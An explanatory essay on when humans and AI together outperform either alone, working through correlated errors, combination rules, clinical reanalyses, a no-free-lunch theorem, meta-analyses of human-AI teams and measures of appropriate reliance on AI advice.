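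Strigini and colleagues point out that the reader also has to judge whether a marked spot is dangerous, and the software does not help her with that. If the software overlooks 10% of tumours, the reader overlooks 20%, and their errors are independent, only 2% of tumours go unnoticed. But if she then dismisses 15% of the tumours she examines, the pair misses $0.02 + 0.15 \times 0.98$, or nearly 17%.

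Engineers learned from software not to assume that failures are independent. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, all the versions run at once, and the majority answer is used. If two versions each fail once in 100 runs and their failures are independent, they fail together once in 10,000 runs. If one in ten of each version's failures is shared with the other, they fail together once in 1,000 runs, so the estimate based on independence is ten times too low.

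*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether different versions of a program fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that reads radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each version had to pass 200 test cases before the researchers ran it on a million more. Six versions never failed in those million tests, and even the worst was right more than 99% of the time. At least two versions failed on the same input in 1,255 of the tests, compared with about 126 expected from the individual failure rates if failures were independent.

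Students working independently made the same mistakes at the same difficult points. Four assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is as good as comparing the angles, which is false when the computer works to limited precision. More than one student, checking whether three points lie on a straight line, remembered that the angle between them could be zero but forgot that it could also be 180 degrees. Shared faults appeared across the two universities as well as within them.

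The experiment used one small problem, and most of the programmers had little professional experience. Supporters of the technique attacked the study, and *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* accused some of them of misstating what it had done. The study concluded only that redundant programs may be less reliable than multiplying their failure rates suggests, and that they may still be worth having. Engineers cannot simply measure how often versions fail together in life-critical systems. *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* argues that experiments cannot justify assuming independence at very low failure rates. If two versions each fail once in 100,000 runs, independence implies one joint failure in ten billion runs, and checking that would take about thirty billion runs without a joint failure.

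*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) measured how much the errors of people and AI overlap on 3,957 questions of the kind that people face when they supervise AI systems, such as whether an AI has lied or is about to do something unsafe. The most common answer of three people was right on 62.5% of the questions, and the AI, a model called Sonnet, was right on 65.3%. Both were wrong on 22%; if their errors were independent, this would have happened on about 13%. On a scale where 0 means unrelated errors and 1 means identical ones, people and AI scored 0.41, while two AI models scored 0.60.

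On 12.7% of the questions the people were right and the AI was wrong, so someone who always picked the correct answer when either gave it would have scored 78%. Some of this room for improvement exists because Shi and colleagues picked tasks on which both people and models make mistakes.

Shi and colleagues also found that people may become a weaker check on an AI when it helps them. When people could see three candidate answers from the AI, each with a short rationale, their answers became more like the AI's. Their accuracy fell from 36.7% to 20.6% on the questions that the AI got wrong and rose by 7.3 points on those it got right. Their overall accuracy barely changed, from 62.5% to 61.7%, which hid both shifts. Shi and colleagues caution that these comparisons between conditions do not establish that the assistance caused the difference.

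Other work from 2026 also points to overlapping errors as the obstacle. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) derives conditions on the correlation between human and AI errors that must hold for a pair to gain from working together, and finds that current models do not meet them on several forecasting benchmarks. Prompting the models to make different errors from people helped only a little. According to *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* (2026), a pair that combines its answers by confidence can outperform its individual members only if the correlation stays below a threshold. This threshold is 0.8 when both members are right 80% of the time, and it falls towards zero as both approach perfect accuracy. The formula is an approximation for judges only slightly better than chance, so the direction of the effect is more reliable than the figure of 0.8.

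### "Either" and "both"

A clinic needs a rule for when the radiologist and the AI disagree. It could recall the patient if either one flags possible disease, or only if both do. Campagner and colleagues call the first rule *diagnostic alertness* and the second *diagnostic skepticism*. Which rule is more accurate depends on how common the disease is.

Suppose the radiologist and the AI each have a sensitivity and a specificity of 90%, and that their errors are independent among women with cancer and also among women without it. Under the "either" rule, they miss a cancer only if both miss it, so sensitivity rises to 99%. But a healthy woman escapes a recall only if both clear her, so specificity falls to 81%. The "both" rule reverses these figures. For 10,000 patients the errors are:

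| | 1% have the disease | 80% have the disease |
|---|---|---|
| One judge alone | 10 missed, 990 false alarms | 800 missed, 200 false alarms |
| Either may raise an alarm | 1 missed, 1,881 false alarms | 80 missed, 380 false alarms |
| Both must agree | 19 missed, 99 false alarms | 1,520 missed, 20 false alarms |

When 1% are ill, the "both" rule produces 118 errors and the "either" rule produces 1,882. When 80% are ill, the "either" rule produces 460 errors and the "both" rule produces 1,540. At 50%, each rule produces as many errors as a single judge, so combining the two opinions does not improve accuracy.

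A screening clinic might still prefer the "either" rule at 1%. It finds 18 more cancers than the "both" rule and recalls 1,782 more healthy women, which is 99 unnecessary recalls for each extra cancer. Accuracy gives equal weight to a missed cancer and an unnecessary recall, but few patients would. The benefits of combining judgments also depend on the radiologist and the AI making errors independently. If they were wrong about exactly the same women, each rule would give the same results as one judge alone.

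### Eight patterns of right and wrong

Radiologists seldom follow a rule as rigid as "either" or "both". They look at the scan again and decide. Campagner and colleagues therefore make no assumption about how people reach the final decision. They record only whether the person's own judgment, the AI's output and the final decision were right (1) or wrong (0), in that order. For example, 101 means the person was right, the AI was wrong and the final decision was right. The table gives the counts of all eight possible patterns in two of the clinical studies that Campagner and colleagues reanalysed. One is the knee study. In the other, clinicians rated the activity of ulcerative colitis, a bowel disease, from endoscopy videos.

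| Pattern | What happened | Knee MRI | Ulcerative colitis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | All wrong | 82 | 182 |
| 001 | Person and AI wrong, final decision right | 1 | 52 |
| 010 | Person wrongly overrode the AI | 238 | 345 |
| 011 | AI corrected the person | 46 | 174 |
| 100 | AI misled the person | 21 | 141 |
| 101 | Person rightly overrode the AI | 202 | 494 |
| 110 | Person and AI right, final decision wrong | 11 | 15 |
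| 111 | All right | 947 | 2,933 |

Three conditions do most of the work in their theory:

- *Human Correction*: when the final decision sides with the person against the AI, the AI is wrong more often than right. This means that 101 is more common than 010.
- *Algorithmic Correction*: when the final decision sides with the AI against the person, the person is wrong more often than right. This means that 011 is more common than 100.
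- *Agreement*: when the person and the AI give the same answer, that answer becomes the final decision. This means that 001 and 110 never occur.

Their Theorem 1 states that if Agreement holds, the pair beats both the person and the AI exactly when Human Correction and Algorithmic Correction both hold. Theorem 4 drops the requirement of Agreement. It states that the pair beats both of them exactly when

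$$P(101) - P(010) > P(110) - P(001)$$

$$P(011) - P(100) > P(110) - P(001)$$

The proof takes only a few lines. To compare the final decision with the AI, ignore every pattern in which both are right or both are wrong, because those cases add equally to their scores. The final decision gains on the AI in patterns 001 and 101 and loses to it in 010 and 110. It is therefore more accurate than the AI exactly when

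$$P(001) + P(101) > P(010) + P(110)$$

Moving two terms to the other side gives the upper inequality of Theorem 4. The lower inequality comes from comparing the final decision with the person's in the same way, where the final decision gains in 001 and 011 and loses in 100 and 110. If Agreement holds, 001 and 110 have probability zero, so both right-hand sides are zero and the inequalities reduce to Human Correction and Algorithmic Correction, which proves Theorem 1.

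The upper inequality restates the joint error formula. In patterns 001 and 101, the AI is wrong but the decision is right, so their total probability is $e\,c$. In patterns 010 and 110, the AI is right but the decision is wrong, so their total probability is $(1-e)\,w$. The inequality is therefore $e\,c > (1-e)\,w$, the same condition as before.

This arithmetic works for any procedure because it doesn't use the reasons for the final decision. For the same reason, it doesn't show how a hospital can produce the right pattern. Human Correction is close to a restatement of success, but it is useful in practice because a hospital can measure it, as long as radiologists record their own judgment before they see the AI's label.

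### What happened in seven clinical studies

In the knee study, the AI was wrong in 306 of 1,548 judgments, and the final answer was right in 203 of those, a catch rate of 66%. The AI was right in the other 1,242, and the final answer was wrong in 249 of them, a false override rate of 20%. The radiologists and the AI together were therefore less accurate than the AI alone. To beat the AI at that catch rate, the radiologists needed a false override rate below about 16% (203/1,242).

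The radiologists and the AI were both wrong at first in only 83 judgments, compared with about 73 expected if their errors were independent, so overlapping errors were not the cause. At least one of them was right nearly 95% of the time, so choosing correctly between them would have given an excellent result. But the radiologists overrode the AI wrongly more often than rightly, so Human Correction did not hold.

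In the colitis study, the clinicians alone were right 83% of the time, the AI alone 80%, and the two together 84%. With the AI's advice, the clinicians gave the right final answer in 546 cases where the AI was wrong, and the wrong one in 360 cases where it was right. But when they were initially wrong and the AI was right, they kept their own answer about twice as often as they changed it (345 times against 174). One reason this did less damage than in the knee study is that the clinicians started out more accurate than the AI, so keeping their own answer was more often the right choice.

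Part of the colitis gain may also have had little to do with the AI. The final decisions were right in 70 more cases than the clinicians' first answers. In 52 cases, the final decision was right even though the clinician's first answer and the AI were both wrong, and in 15 cases it was wrong even though both were right. The difference accounts for 37 of the 70 additional correct decisions. Some clinicians may have improved because they looked a second time, but the counts include no clinicians who looked twice without an AI.

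Here are the results for all seven studies:

| Study | Person alone | AI alone | Final decision | AI errors rescued | Right AI answers spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee MRI | 76% | 80% | 77% | 203 | 249 |
| Heart traces (ECG) | 59% | 70% | 66% | 72 | 102 |
| Spinal X-rays | 79% | 78% | 88% | 55 | 25 |
| Endoscopy, bleeding | 73% | 83% | 78% | 414 | 702 |
| Endoscopy, inflammation | 78% | 81% | 80% | 339 | 360 |
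| Endoscopy, colitis | 83% | 80% | 84% | 546 | 360 |
| Endoscopy, colorectal lesions | 77% | 73% | 80% | 1,199 | 424 |

The final decisions were better than the person's own judgments in all seven studies, but better than the AI's in only three. Algorithmic Correction held in every study, and Human Correction failed only in the four where the pair did worse than the AI. A later meta-analysis of many more experiments gives a better idea of how typical this performance is.

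In those four studies the AI was more accurate than the people, while in the three successes the people were slightly more accurate. Campagner and colleagues interpret this pattern as their "dominance trap", but it could arise even if people had not become less willing to correct the AI. When the AI is more accurate, it is right in most disagreements, so people who usually stick with their own answer will usually be wrong to do so.

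The spinal X-ray study had the largest gain, about nine points, although it did not meet the Agreement condition. The final decision was wrong in 16 cases where the orthopaedic surgeon and the AI were both right, and right in only 10 cases where both were wrong, a net loss of 6. But the surgeons rightly overrode the AI 45 times and wrongly overrode it 9 times, a net gain of 36. The AI corrected the surgeons 38 times and misled them 5 times, a net gain of 33. These gains outweighed the loss, as Theorem 4 requires.

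Campagner and colleagues do not present these data as a controlled validation. Five of the seven AIs were simulated, including all four in the studies where the pair lost. The person who writes a simulated AI's answers chooses which cases it gets wrong, and a real system might fail on different ones. In every study the clinicians answered before they saw the AI's output, so the results may not carry over to clinics where they see that output first. Each clinician also judged many cases, which makes small differences, such as the one in the inflammation study, hard to distinguish from chance.

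Three of the studies report more judgments than they would have if each reader had judged each case once. The knee study has 1,548 judgments, but 12 radiologists reading 120 scans would give 1,440. The heart study has 840, but 21 readers and 20 traces would give 420. The X-ray study has 288, but 7 readers and 12 images would give 84. Some people may have judged the same case more than once under different conditions. The percentages for the three smallest studies depend on these data, but the theorems do not.

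### No free lunch

A hospital might try to avoid this problem by having a computer, instead of the radiologist, decide how to combine her judgment with the AI's. Suppose she and the AI each give a well-calibrated probability of cancer for every scan. The computer could average the two probabilities or use the more confident one.

In *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024) study fixed rules that turn the calibrated probabilities of two or more judges into a yes or a no. They call a rule "reliable" if in every possible setting it is at least as accurate as the *least* accurate judge, which is a very low bar. They call it "non-collaborative" if it always adopts the answer of one particular judge, except possibly when some judge is completely certain. (If the favoured judge is at exactly 50%, the rule must give the same answer every time.) They prove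 that every reliable rule is non-collaborative. So a rule that really combines the judges' opinions will, in some settings, be less accurate than every one of them.

A small example built by their method shows how this can happen. A clinic has 34 scans:

| Scans | Truth | Radiologist's probability of cancer | AI's probability of cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Cancer | 60% | 20% |
| 2 | Healthy | 60% | 0% |
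| 12 | Healthy | 0% | 20% |
| 3 | Cancer | 20% | 60% |
| 2 | Healthy | 0% | 60% |
| 12 | Healthy | 20% | 0% |

The radiologist and the AI are both perfectly calibrated. The radiologist gives a 60% probability of cancer to five scans, three of which show cancer, and a 20% probability to fifteen scans, three of which also show cancer. Alone, she would flag the five scans at 60% and clear the rest, making five errors: two false alarms and three missed cancers. By symmetry, the AI alone would also make five errors.

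If the clinic follows the more confident judge, it clears all six women who have cancer. On their scans, one judge estimates a 60% chance of cancer and the other 20%, and the clinic goes with 20% because it is further from 50%. It makes six errors, more than either judge would have made alone. Averaging the two estimates gives 40% for these women and leads to the same six errors.

The general proof works the same way. A rule that does not always follow the same judge must go against each judge on at least one combination of probabilities. For each judge, Peng and colleagues build a batch of cases around such a combination, so that the rule does worse than that judge and no better than the others. When they mix the batches, the rule does worse than every judge.

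The missing information is in the table, where the patient has cancer whenever one judge is at 60% and the other at 20%. A clinic that had recorded both probabilities and the eventual diagnoses would know this and could classify all 34 scans correctly. Calibration measures how often each judge is right at a given level of confidence, but not how often they are right when the other judge disagrees in a particular way. Learning that requires data on both judges' answers to the same cases, and the methods that train an AI to pass some cases to a person depend on such data.

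If three jurors are each right 70% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority vote is right 78% of the time. This is the principle behind Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785. The theorem assumes independent errors, but nobody can guarantee that a person and an AI will make them.

The remaining exception is a calibrated judge who puts a probability at exactly 0% or 100%. No other opinion can change that probability, so the rule can safely follow that judge. On this basis, Peng and colleagues suggest that one party make the decisions and the other overrule only obvious mistakes. A confidence of 95% is not enough, because a judge who is 95% confident might still be wrong in most of the cases where the other party disagrees. People who feel certain are also sometimes wrong, so a clinic would have to check how often its radiologists' "obvious" corrections are right.

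The theorem covers rules that use a fresh probability from each party for every case, which makes it stronger than Campagner and colleagues' description of it as covering rules that depend only on the two parties' overall accuracy. It is a worst-case result, so it does not show how often the worst case occurs in practice. It covers yes-or-no decisions scored by accuracy and does not address decisions with more than two possible answers. If the score is instead the squared distance between the probability and the truth, averaging the two parties' probabilities never does worse than the party with the worse score.

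The theorem also does not apply directly to a radiologist who looks at the scan again after seeing the AI's label. Unlike a fixed rule for combining two probabilities, she can use details of the image that neither probability captures. A second look may help her choose between the answers, although it did not help the knee radiologists enough to beat the AI.

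## Whether people with AI outperform the better of the two

The seven clinical studies were a small sample, and most of their AIs were simulated. Pooled results from hundreds of other experiments in which people work with an AI give a better idea of what usually happens. Whether people with AI perform better depends heavily on what they are compared with.

*Augmentation* means that the pair is more accurate than the person alone. It matters to a hospital deciding whether to give the AI to radiologists who must sign every report anyway. Complementarity, which also requires the pair to be more accurate than the AI alone, matters to a hospital that could assign the work to either the radiologist or the AI. The knee radiologists showed augmentation but not complementarity.

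### 106 experiments

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, looked for experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023 that measured people alone, the AI alone and the two together. Of the 5,126 papers they found, 74 qualified. These papers reported 106 experiments, which yielded 370 effect sizes because many tested several versions of the AI or used several measures of performance. In over 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's output.

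The experiments used different scales, such as accuracy, error and quality ratings. To put them on one scale, Vaccaro and colleagues computed Hedges' *g*, which expresses the difference between two averages as a multiple of the spread in individual scores:

$$g \approx \left(1 - \frac{3}{4(n_1+n_2)-9}\right)\frac{M_1 - M_2}{s}$$

Here $M_1$ and $M_2$ are the average scores of the two groups, $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the numbers of people in them, and $s$ is their pooled standard deviation. The bracket corrects for a tendency to overestimate differences in small samples. Suppose 20 doctors with an AI average 74%, 20 doctors without it average 70%, and the standard deviation is 10 points. The difference is 0.4 standard deviations, which the correction reduces to 0.39. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one. The same *g* can correspond to different numbers of errors,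 since a *g* of 0.2 is a difference of two percentage points if the standard deviation is ten points and one percentage point if it is five.

| Comparison | *g* | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Pair against the person alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Pair against the better of the two | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| ...in decision tasks | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| ...in creation tasks | +0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
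| ...when the person was better alone | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| ...when the AI was better alone | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

People usually did better with an AI than without one, but on average the stronger of the two would have done better still alone. This negative result is fairly robust, since the estimate stayed between −0.28 and −0.19 when Vaccaro and colleagues left out one effect size, experiment or paper at a time. The estimated gain over people alone may be too high, because the less precise studies tended to report larger gains, which can happen when disappointing results go unpublished. They found no such pattern in the comparison with the better of the two.

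Neither average is much use for predicting what will happen at a particular hospital. Nearly 98% of the variation in the comparison with the better of the two came from something other than sampling error, so the experiments had very different results. Whether the AI explained its answers or showed its confidence made no significant difference on average, but the type of task did. In decision tasks, which supplied about 85% of the effect sizes, people chose from a fixed set of options, as a radiologist does when deciding whether to recall a patient. In creation tasks, they produced open-ended work, such as a text or an image. Creation tasks supplied only 34 effect sizes, too few to establish that people with AI outperform the better of the two on them.

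### Hotel reviews, birds and satellite images

The results in the table differ most by whether the human or the AI was better alone. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with *Improving Human-AI Collaboration With Descriptions of AI Behavior* (Cabrera, Perer and Hong, 2023), which used the same experimental design for three tasks. Online workers spotted fake hotel reviews, identified birds or classified satellite images, with about 25 people in each condition. The "AI" was a set of 30 prepared answers, of which 22 (73%) were right, although the researchers told participants it was 90% accurate. It made one error on 20 ordinary items and seven on ten items of two particular kinds, such as woodpeckers of two similar species. On those ten items, some participants saw a warning about how often the AI was right.

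| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with the AI and warnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Satellite images | about 90% | 73% | no significant change |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better than the AI overall are also better at deciding when to trust it. For example, a participant who can identify woodpeckers can see when the AI has mislabeled one. But a participant who judges only 55% of hotel reviews correctly is doing little better than chance, so she has little basis for telling which of the AI's answers are wrong.

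The experiment supports this explanation only in part. On one pair of woodpecker species, participants in the bird task who saw the AI's labels without warnings did worse than people with no AI. They could tell the birds apart but followed the wrong labels, and the warnings restored their accuracy. The satellite task is a more direct problem for the explanation, because people were far better than the AI there and still gained nothing measurable. However, they had few errors to correct, and with groups of 25 a small improvement would be easy to miss.

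### Discernment or habit

As in the seven clinical studies, people could produce the same pattern by tending to stick with their own answers, even if they were equally good at judging the AI in both situations. Suppose a person and an AI make independent errors on 1,000 yes-or-no cases. When they disagree, the person keeps her own answer 80% of the time if it is right and 60% of the time if it is wrong. She has some ability to tell which answer is right, but she also strongly favors her own.

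| | Person 80% accurate, AI 70% | Person 70% accurate, AI 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 560 | 560 |
| Only the person right, and she keeps her answer | 192 of 240 | 112 of 140 |
| Only the AI right, and she switches to its answer | 56 of 140 | 96 of 240 |
| Right final decisions | 808 | 768 |

In both columns, the better of the two would get 800 right alone. The pair gets more than 800 right when the person is better and fewer when the AI is better, even though the person's discernment is the same in both.

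People still need some discernment for the pair to beat both individual scores. If they picked one of the two answers at random, the pair's accuracy would fall between those scores. The +0.46 in the experiments rules out random picking, but it does not show that people are more discerning when they are the better judges.

To separate the two explanations, researchers need to know how often people keep their right and wrong first answers. In the knee study, where the AI was better, the radiologists kept 91% of their right answers and 84% of their wrong ones when the AI disagreed. In the colitis study, where the clinicians were slightly better, they kept 78% and 66%. The gap is a little wider in the colitis study (12 points against 7), as Vaccaro and colleagues' explanation predicts, but two studies of different diseases and doctors can't show which explanation is right. The answer matters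 for training because a hospital could correct a habit by telling radiologists whether they or the AI are more often right, but to improve discernment it would have to teach them to recognise the AI's particular errors.

### Experiments without feedback

Participants in most of these experiments had little chance to develop discernment. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) re-examined the same 74 papers for what participants could learn as they worked. A typical study had one session, a median of 30 cases, no practice and no *outcome feedback* (being told whether an answer was right). Only 10 of the 74 gave such feedback in any condition.

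With feedback, human-AI pairs did slightly better than the better of the two alone (*g* = 0.12), and without it slightly worse (*g* = −0.17). Berger and colleagues estimate the difference between the groups at 0.34 (95% interval −0.01 to 0.69), which need not equal the gap between those two figures because it is estimated separately. The data are about 2.4 times as probable if feedback makes a difference as if it doesn't, which is weak evidence that it does.

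Feedback made a larger difference when the AI also gave explanations. Pairs with both explanations and feedback had a *g* of 0.30, against −0.31 for pairs with explanations alone. Without explanations, feedback made no clear difference. People may need to learn which explanations accompany wrong answers before explanations help them. But only 24 effect sizes came from conditions with both, and the interval for those ran from −0.18 to 0.48.

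None of the 74 studies randomly assigned participants to receive feedback or not, so something else about the studies that provided it could explain the difference. The difference persisted when Berger and colleagues adjusted for other features of the studies one at a time, which supports feedback as the cause, but less strongly than an experiment would. Session averages may also understate the benefit of feedback because they include the early cases, before participants had learned anything. In three studies with data on individual cases, people followed a better AI more closely as they went on, but only where they had useful signals to learn from.

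Even if feedback works, a clinic may not be able to provide it. If a radiologist flags a woman's scan, she will have a biopsy within weeks, but a missed tumour may not be found for a year or more. Berger and colleagues warn that delayed or noisy feedback hinders learning. Their result is a reason to doubt that the average of −0.23 is a fixed limit on what pairs can do, but a weaker reason to expect that existing clinics already do better.

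### Language models

The search by Vaccaro and colleagues ended in June 2023, seven months after the release of ChatGPT, and most of the systems in the studies they found were older kinds of AI that classified images or predicted outcomes. *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that they found no overall effect in either direction when they looked only at studies from 2022 and 2023. That left open the possibility that newer systems would work better with people.

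Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) limited their second analysis to generative AI, which produces text, images or code. Their October 2026 preprint, in *AutoAnalysis*, pools 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis. People with AI again did better than people alone (*g* = +0.53) but worse than the better of the two (*g* = −0.35, 95% interval −0.52 to −0.18). Leaving out eight unusual experiments reduces the loss to −0.20. The interval overlaps with the one from 2024, so these figures don't show that human-AI pairs have become worse.

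Only 171 of the effect sizes, from 54 experiments, could be used for the comparison with the better of the two, because most researchers had not measured how the AI performed alone, and those 54 experiments may not be typical. AI agents also searched for the papers, selected them and extracted the data. Vaccaro and colleagues checked 30 papers at each stage, and a model from another company agreed with 90% of the first-stage selections and 83% of the final ones. They describe their own checks as only a sanity check and ask for larger independent audits.

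The analysis includes only peer-reviewed work, so many of its models are older than those now in use. Newer models will more often outperform the people they work with, and the earlier experiments found losses when the AI was better than the people. The AI alone already outperformed people alone on decision tasks, while the two performed more similarly on creation tasks.

Creation tasks do not guarantee a gain either. In *Designing human and generative AI collaboration*, Hosanagar and Ahn (2026) compared three ways of writing a 1,000-word creative text with a language model. When the model led the work from first ideas to editing and people mainly accepted or rejected its output, the texts were worse and less varied, and the writers were less satisfied. All three ways took about the same time.

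### Is complementarity the right standard?

Gonzalez, Donahue and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a science of human–AI teaming for decision making*, treat complementarity, where the team outperforms both the person and the AI alone, as the goal of any human-AI team, since otherwise one could use the person or the AI alone. On this view, a hospital that reports only that its radiologists improved with an AI has left out the important comparison, which is with the AI alone. If the AI alone would have made fewer errors, some patients received wrong reports because a person was involved.

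Ferrario and colleagues count complementarity as one piece of evidence for reliability but argue against making it the standard. It only compares the pair's performance with that of each member, so two poor judges can achieve it. It also can't be measured until the correct answers are known, so a radiologist can't use it to decide whether to follow the AI's label. They acknowledge that this is true of every accuracy figure, but complementarity is harder to measure than most because someone must record the person's answer, the AI's answer and the final decision separately.

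An average gain can also hide a loss for one group. Suppose a radiologist and an AI read 1,000 scans, 200 of them of dense breast tissue. The radiologist alone makes 80 errors, the AI alone makes 70, and the pair makes 60. On the dense scans, however, the radiologist alone makes 24 errors, the AI alone makes 22, and the pair makes 36. Women with dense tissue are then worse off with the pair than with either one alone.

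The standard also ignores the time and work that joint decisions require. Ferrario and colleagues describe Clarice, a forensic examiner who uses a speaker-recognition tool to compare voices on recordings. She and the tool are both accurate and usually agree. Working together improves the results slightly, but each extra round of comparison takes time, needs documentation that will stand up in court and delays other cases. Her laboratory may reasonably decide that the gain doesn't justify the extra work and delay.

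They advise regulators not to require complementarity. The earlier example shows how such a rule could backfire, since a hospital could meet it by buying the less accurate AI. The person in that example is right in 800 of 1,000 cases alone. With an AI that is 70% accurate, the pair is right in 808 cases and passes. If she gets an AI that is 90% accurate and keeps the same habits, the pair is right in 856 cases but fails, because the AI alone would be right in 900.

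None of this answers the objection that 856 is less than 900. A hospital that keeps a person in the decision when the AI alone would be more accurate needs another reason. The law may require a doctor's signature, in which case the AI alone is not an option and augmentation is the relevant measure. Vaccaro and colleagues accept this, and also suggest that people may be worth keeping if they prevent rare but very harmful errors. Suppose that in 10,000 cases the AI alone makes 50 ordinary errors and 2 disastrous ones, while the pair makes 70 and 1. The pair makes more errors in total, but it does less harm if one disaster is worse than 20 ordinary errors. It is hard to show that the person prevents the disaster, because an event that happens once or twice in 10,000 cases takes a very long record to measure.

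Values and accountability are reasons to involve a person even if that person doesn't improve the answer. Gonzalez and colleagues argue that an AI cannot bear responsibility, so people should set the goals and sign off on consequential decisions. Someone has to decide how many unnecessary recalls are acceptable for each cancer found, and a patient may be entitled to a decision from a person who can answer for it. These are good reasons to give people authority over how a system works, but they less clearly justify having a person review every scan, since a doctor could be accountable for the screening programme without reading each image. A hospital that keeps individual review for these reasons should still measure how the AI performs alone, so that it knows how many additional errors the review causes.

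## Appropriate reliance on AI advice

The knee radiologists relied on the AI too little. When they disagreed with it, they usually kept their own answers, even though the AI was right more often in those cases. Other doctors rely on AI too much and sign wrong labels that they could have corrected. *Appropriate reliance* lies between the two, but researchers disagree about how to recognise it. Some judge a decision to follow the AI by whether its advice turned out to be right, and others by whether following it was the better choice given what the person could know at the time.

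### Scoring reliance by the outcome

Max Schemmer and colleagues define appropriate reliance as the ability to tell right advice from wrong advice and to act on the difference. Accepting wrong advice is then over-reliance, and rejecting right advice is under-reliance. To measure both, researchers have a person answer first, show her the AI's advice and let her answer again. They then compute two ratios from the cases in which she and the AI disagreed:

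$$\text{relative AI reliance} = \frac{\text{times she switched to the AI's right answer}}{\text{times she was wrong and the AI was right}}$$

$$\text{relative self-reliance} = \frac{\text{times she kept her own right answer}}{\text{times she was right and the AI was wrong}}$$

Someone with perfect judgment would score 100% on both ratios. The knee radiologists scored 16% on the first and 91% on the second. Neither ratio means much alone, because a person who ignores the AI completely gets 0% on the first and 100% on the second. If someone follows the AI equally often whether it is right or wrong, the two ratios add up to 100%. The radiologists' ratios add up to 107%, so they did only slightly better than that.

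This outcome-based definition can count a person as over-relying on an AI even when following it was her best choice. Suppose a radiologist is right on 80% of scans, her AI is right on 95%, and their errors are independent. In 1,000 scans they disagree on 230, and the AI is right on 190 of those. Unless something about a particular scan favours her own reading, she should follow the AI every time. She will then be wrong on 40 of the 230 scans, and the definition counts all 40 as over-reliance. Her relative self-reliance is zero, although nothing available to her could have shown which 40 they were. The definition also counts her as under-relying if she rejects a correct label for a good reason, and as relying appropriately if she picks the right answer by tossing a coin.

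Researchers can at least count outcomes without guessing what a person could have known. The two ratios show how much a better-informed person might have gained, which can help a hospital decide whether to look for better cues. They are less suitable for judging the radiologist herself.

Researchers have not agreed on a definition of appropriate reliance. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) found 22 experiments that measured it objectively, and sorted them into three views of what it is. Twenty of the 22 tested novices. Attempts to improve people's reliance helped in seven studies, made it worse in five and had no clear effect in six. In *Over-Relying on Reliance*, Sivaraman, Morrison and colleagues (2025) argue that measures of trust, reliance and acceptance often fail to capture when an AI is useful to clinicians. For example, a radiologist may reject an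 AI's "suspicious" label but find something else because the label made her look longer.

### The wrong rate and the wrong cases

Counting outcomes can also lead to contradictory advice. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility. Of the other 40, 12 were wrong. The last column below applies the reported rates to those 40 mammograms.

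| Readers | Right when the suggestion was right | Right when it was wrong | Right overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | about 62% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | about 64% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | about 71% |

The inexperienced readers made 38 errors per 100 mammograms. The AI's suggestions were right 70% of the time, so copying every one would have produced only 30 errors, which suggests that the readers should have relied on the AI more. But about 24 of their 38 errors came from wrong suggestions that they failed to correct, and only 14 from right suggestions that they rejected, which suggests that they should have relied on it less. The AI was simulated and the researchers chose how often it was wrong, so these percentages do not apply to a real clinic, but the same contradiction could arise in other settings.

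Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, resolve it by defining reliance without mentioning whether the AI was right. A person's reliance level is the probability that she goes with the AI when the two disagree:

$$\gamma = \Pr(\text{final decision} = \text{AI's answer} \mid \text{AI's answer} \neq \text{person's answer})$$

They then imagine an ideal user who sees the same case, first answer and advice as the real user. She knows how often the human and the AI are each right in cases that look like this one, and she picks whichever answer is more likely to be right. Her reliance level is the appropriate one, so following the AI more often than she does is over-reliance and following it less often is under-reliance. By this standard, the radiologist with the 95% AI did not over-rely on it in those 40 scans, because the ideal user would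 also have followed the AI and been wrong.

Here is an example with 100 disagreements over yes-or-no questions, with the AI right in 60 and the person right in 40. Always following the AI gives 60 right answers. It might seem sensible to follow it 60% of the time, to match its success rate, but doing so at random gives only

$$0.6 \times 60 + 0.4 \times 40 = 52$$

To beat 60, the person needs a cue. Suppose that 65 of the images are sharp and 35 are blurred. The AI is right on 50 of the sharp images but only 10 of the blurred ones, so the person is right on the other 25 blurred ones. An ideal user follows the AI on the sharp images and her own judgment on the blurred ones, and gets 75 right. A second person also follows the AI 65 times but gets only 65 right. Her reliance level is perfect, but she loses 10 right answers because she misreads the cue, following the AI on about ten blurred images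 and overruling it on about ten sharp ones.

| How the person uses the AI | Times she follows it | Right | Lost to the wrong rate | Lost to misreading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads the cue perfectly | 65 | 75 | 0 | 0 |
| Follows as often, but partly on the wrong cases | 65 | 65 | 0 | 10 |
| Always follows | 100 | 60 | 15 | 0 |
| Follows 60 times, at random | 60 | 52 | about 3 | about 20 |
| Reads the cue well but follows too rarely | 35 | about 59 | about 16 | 0 |

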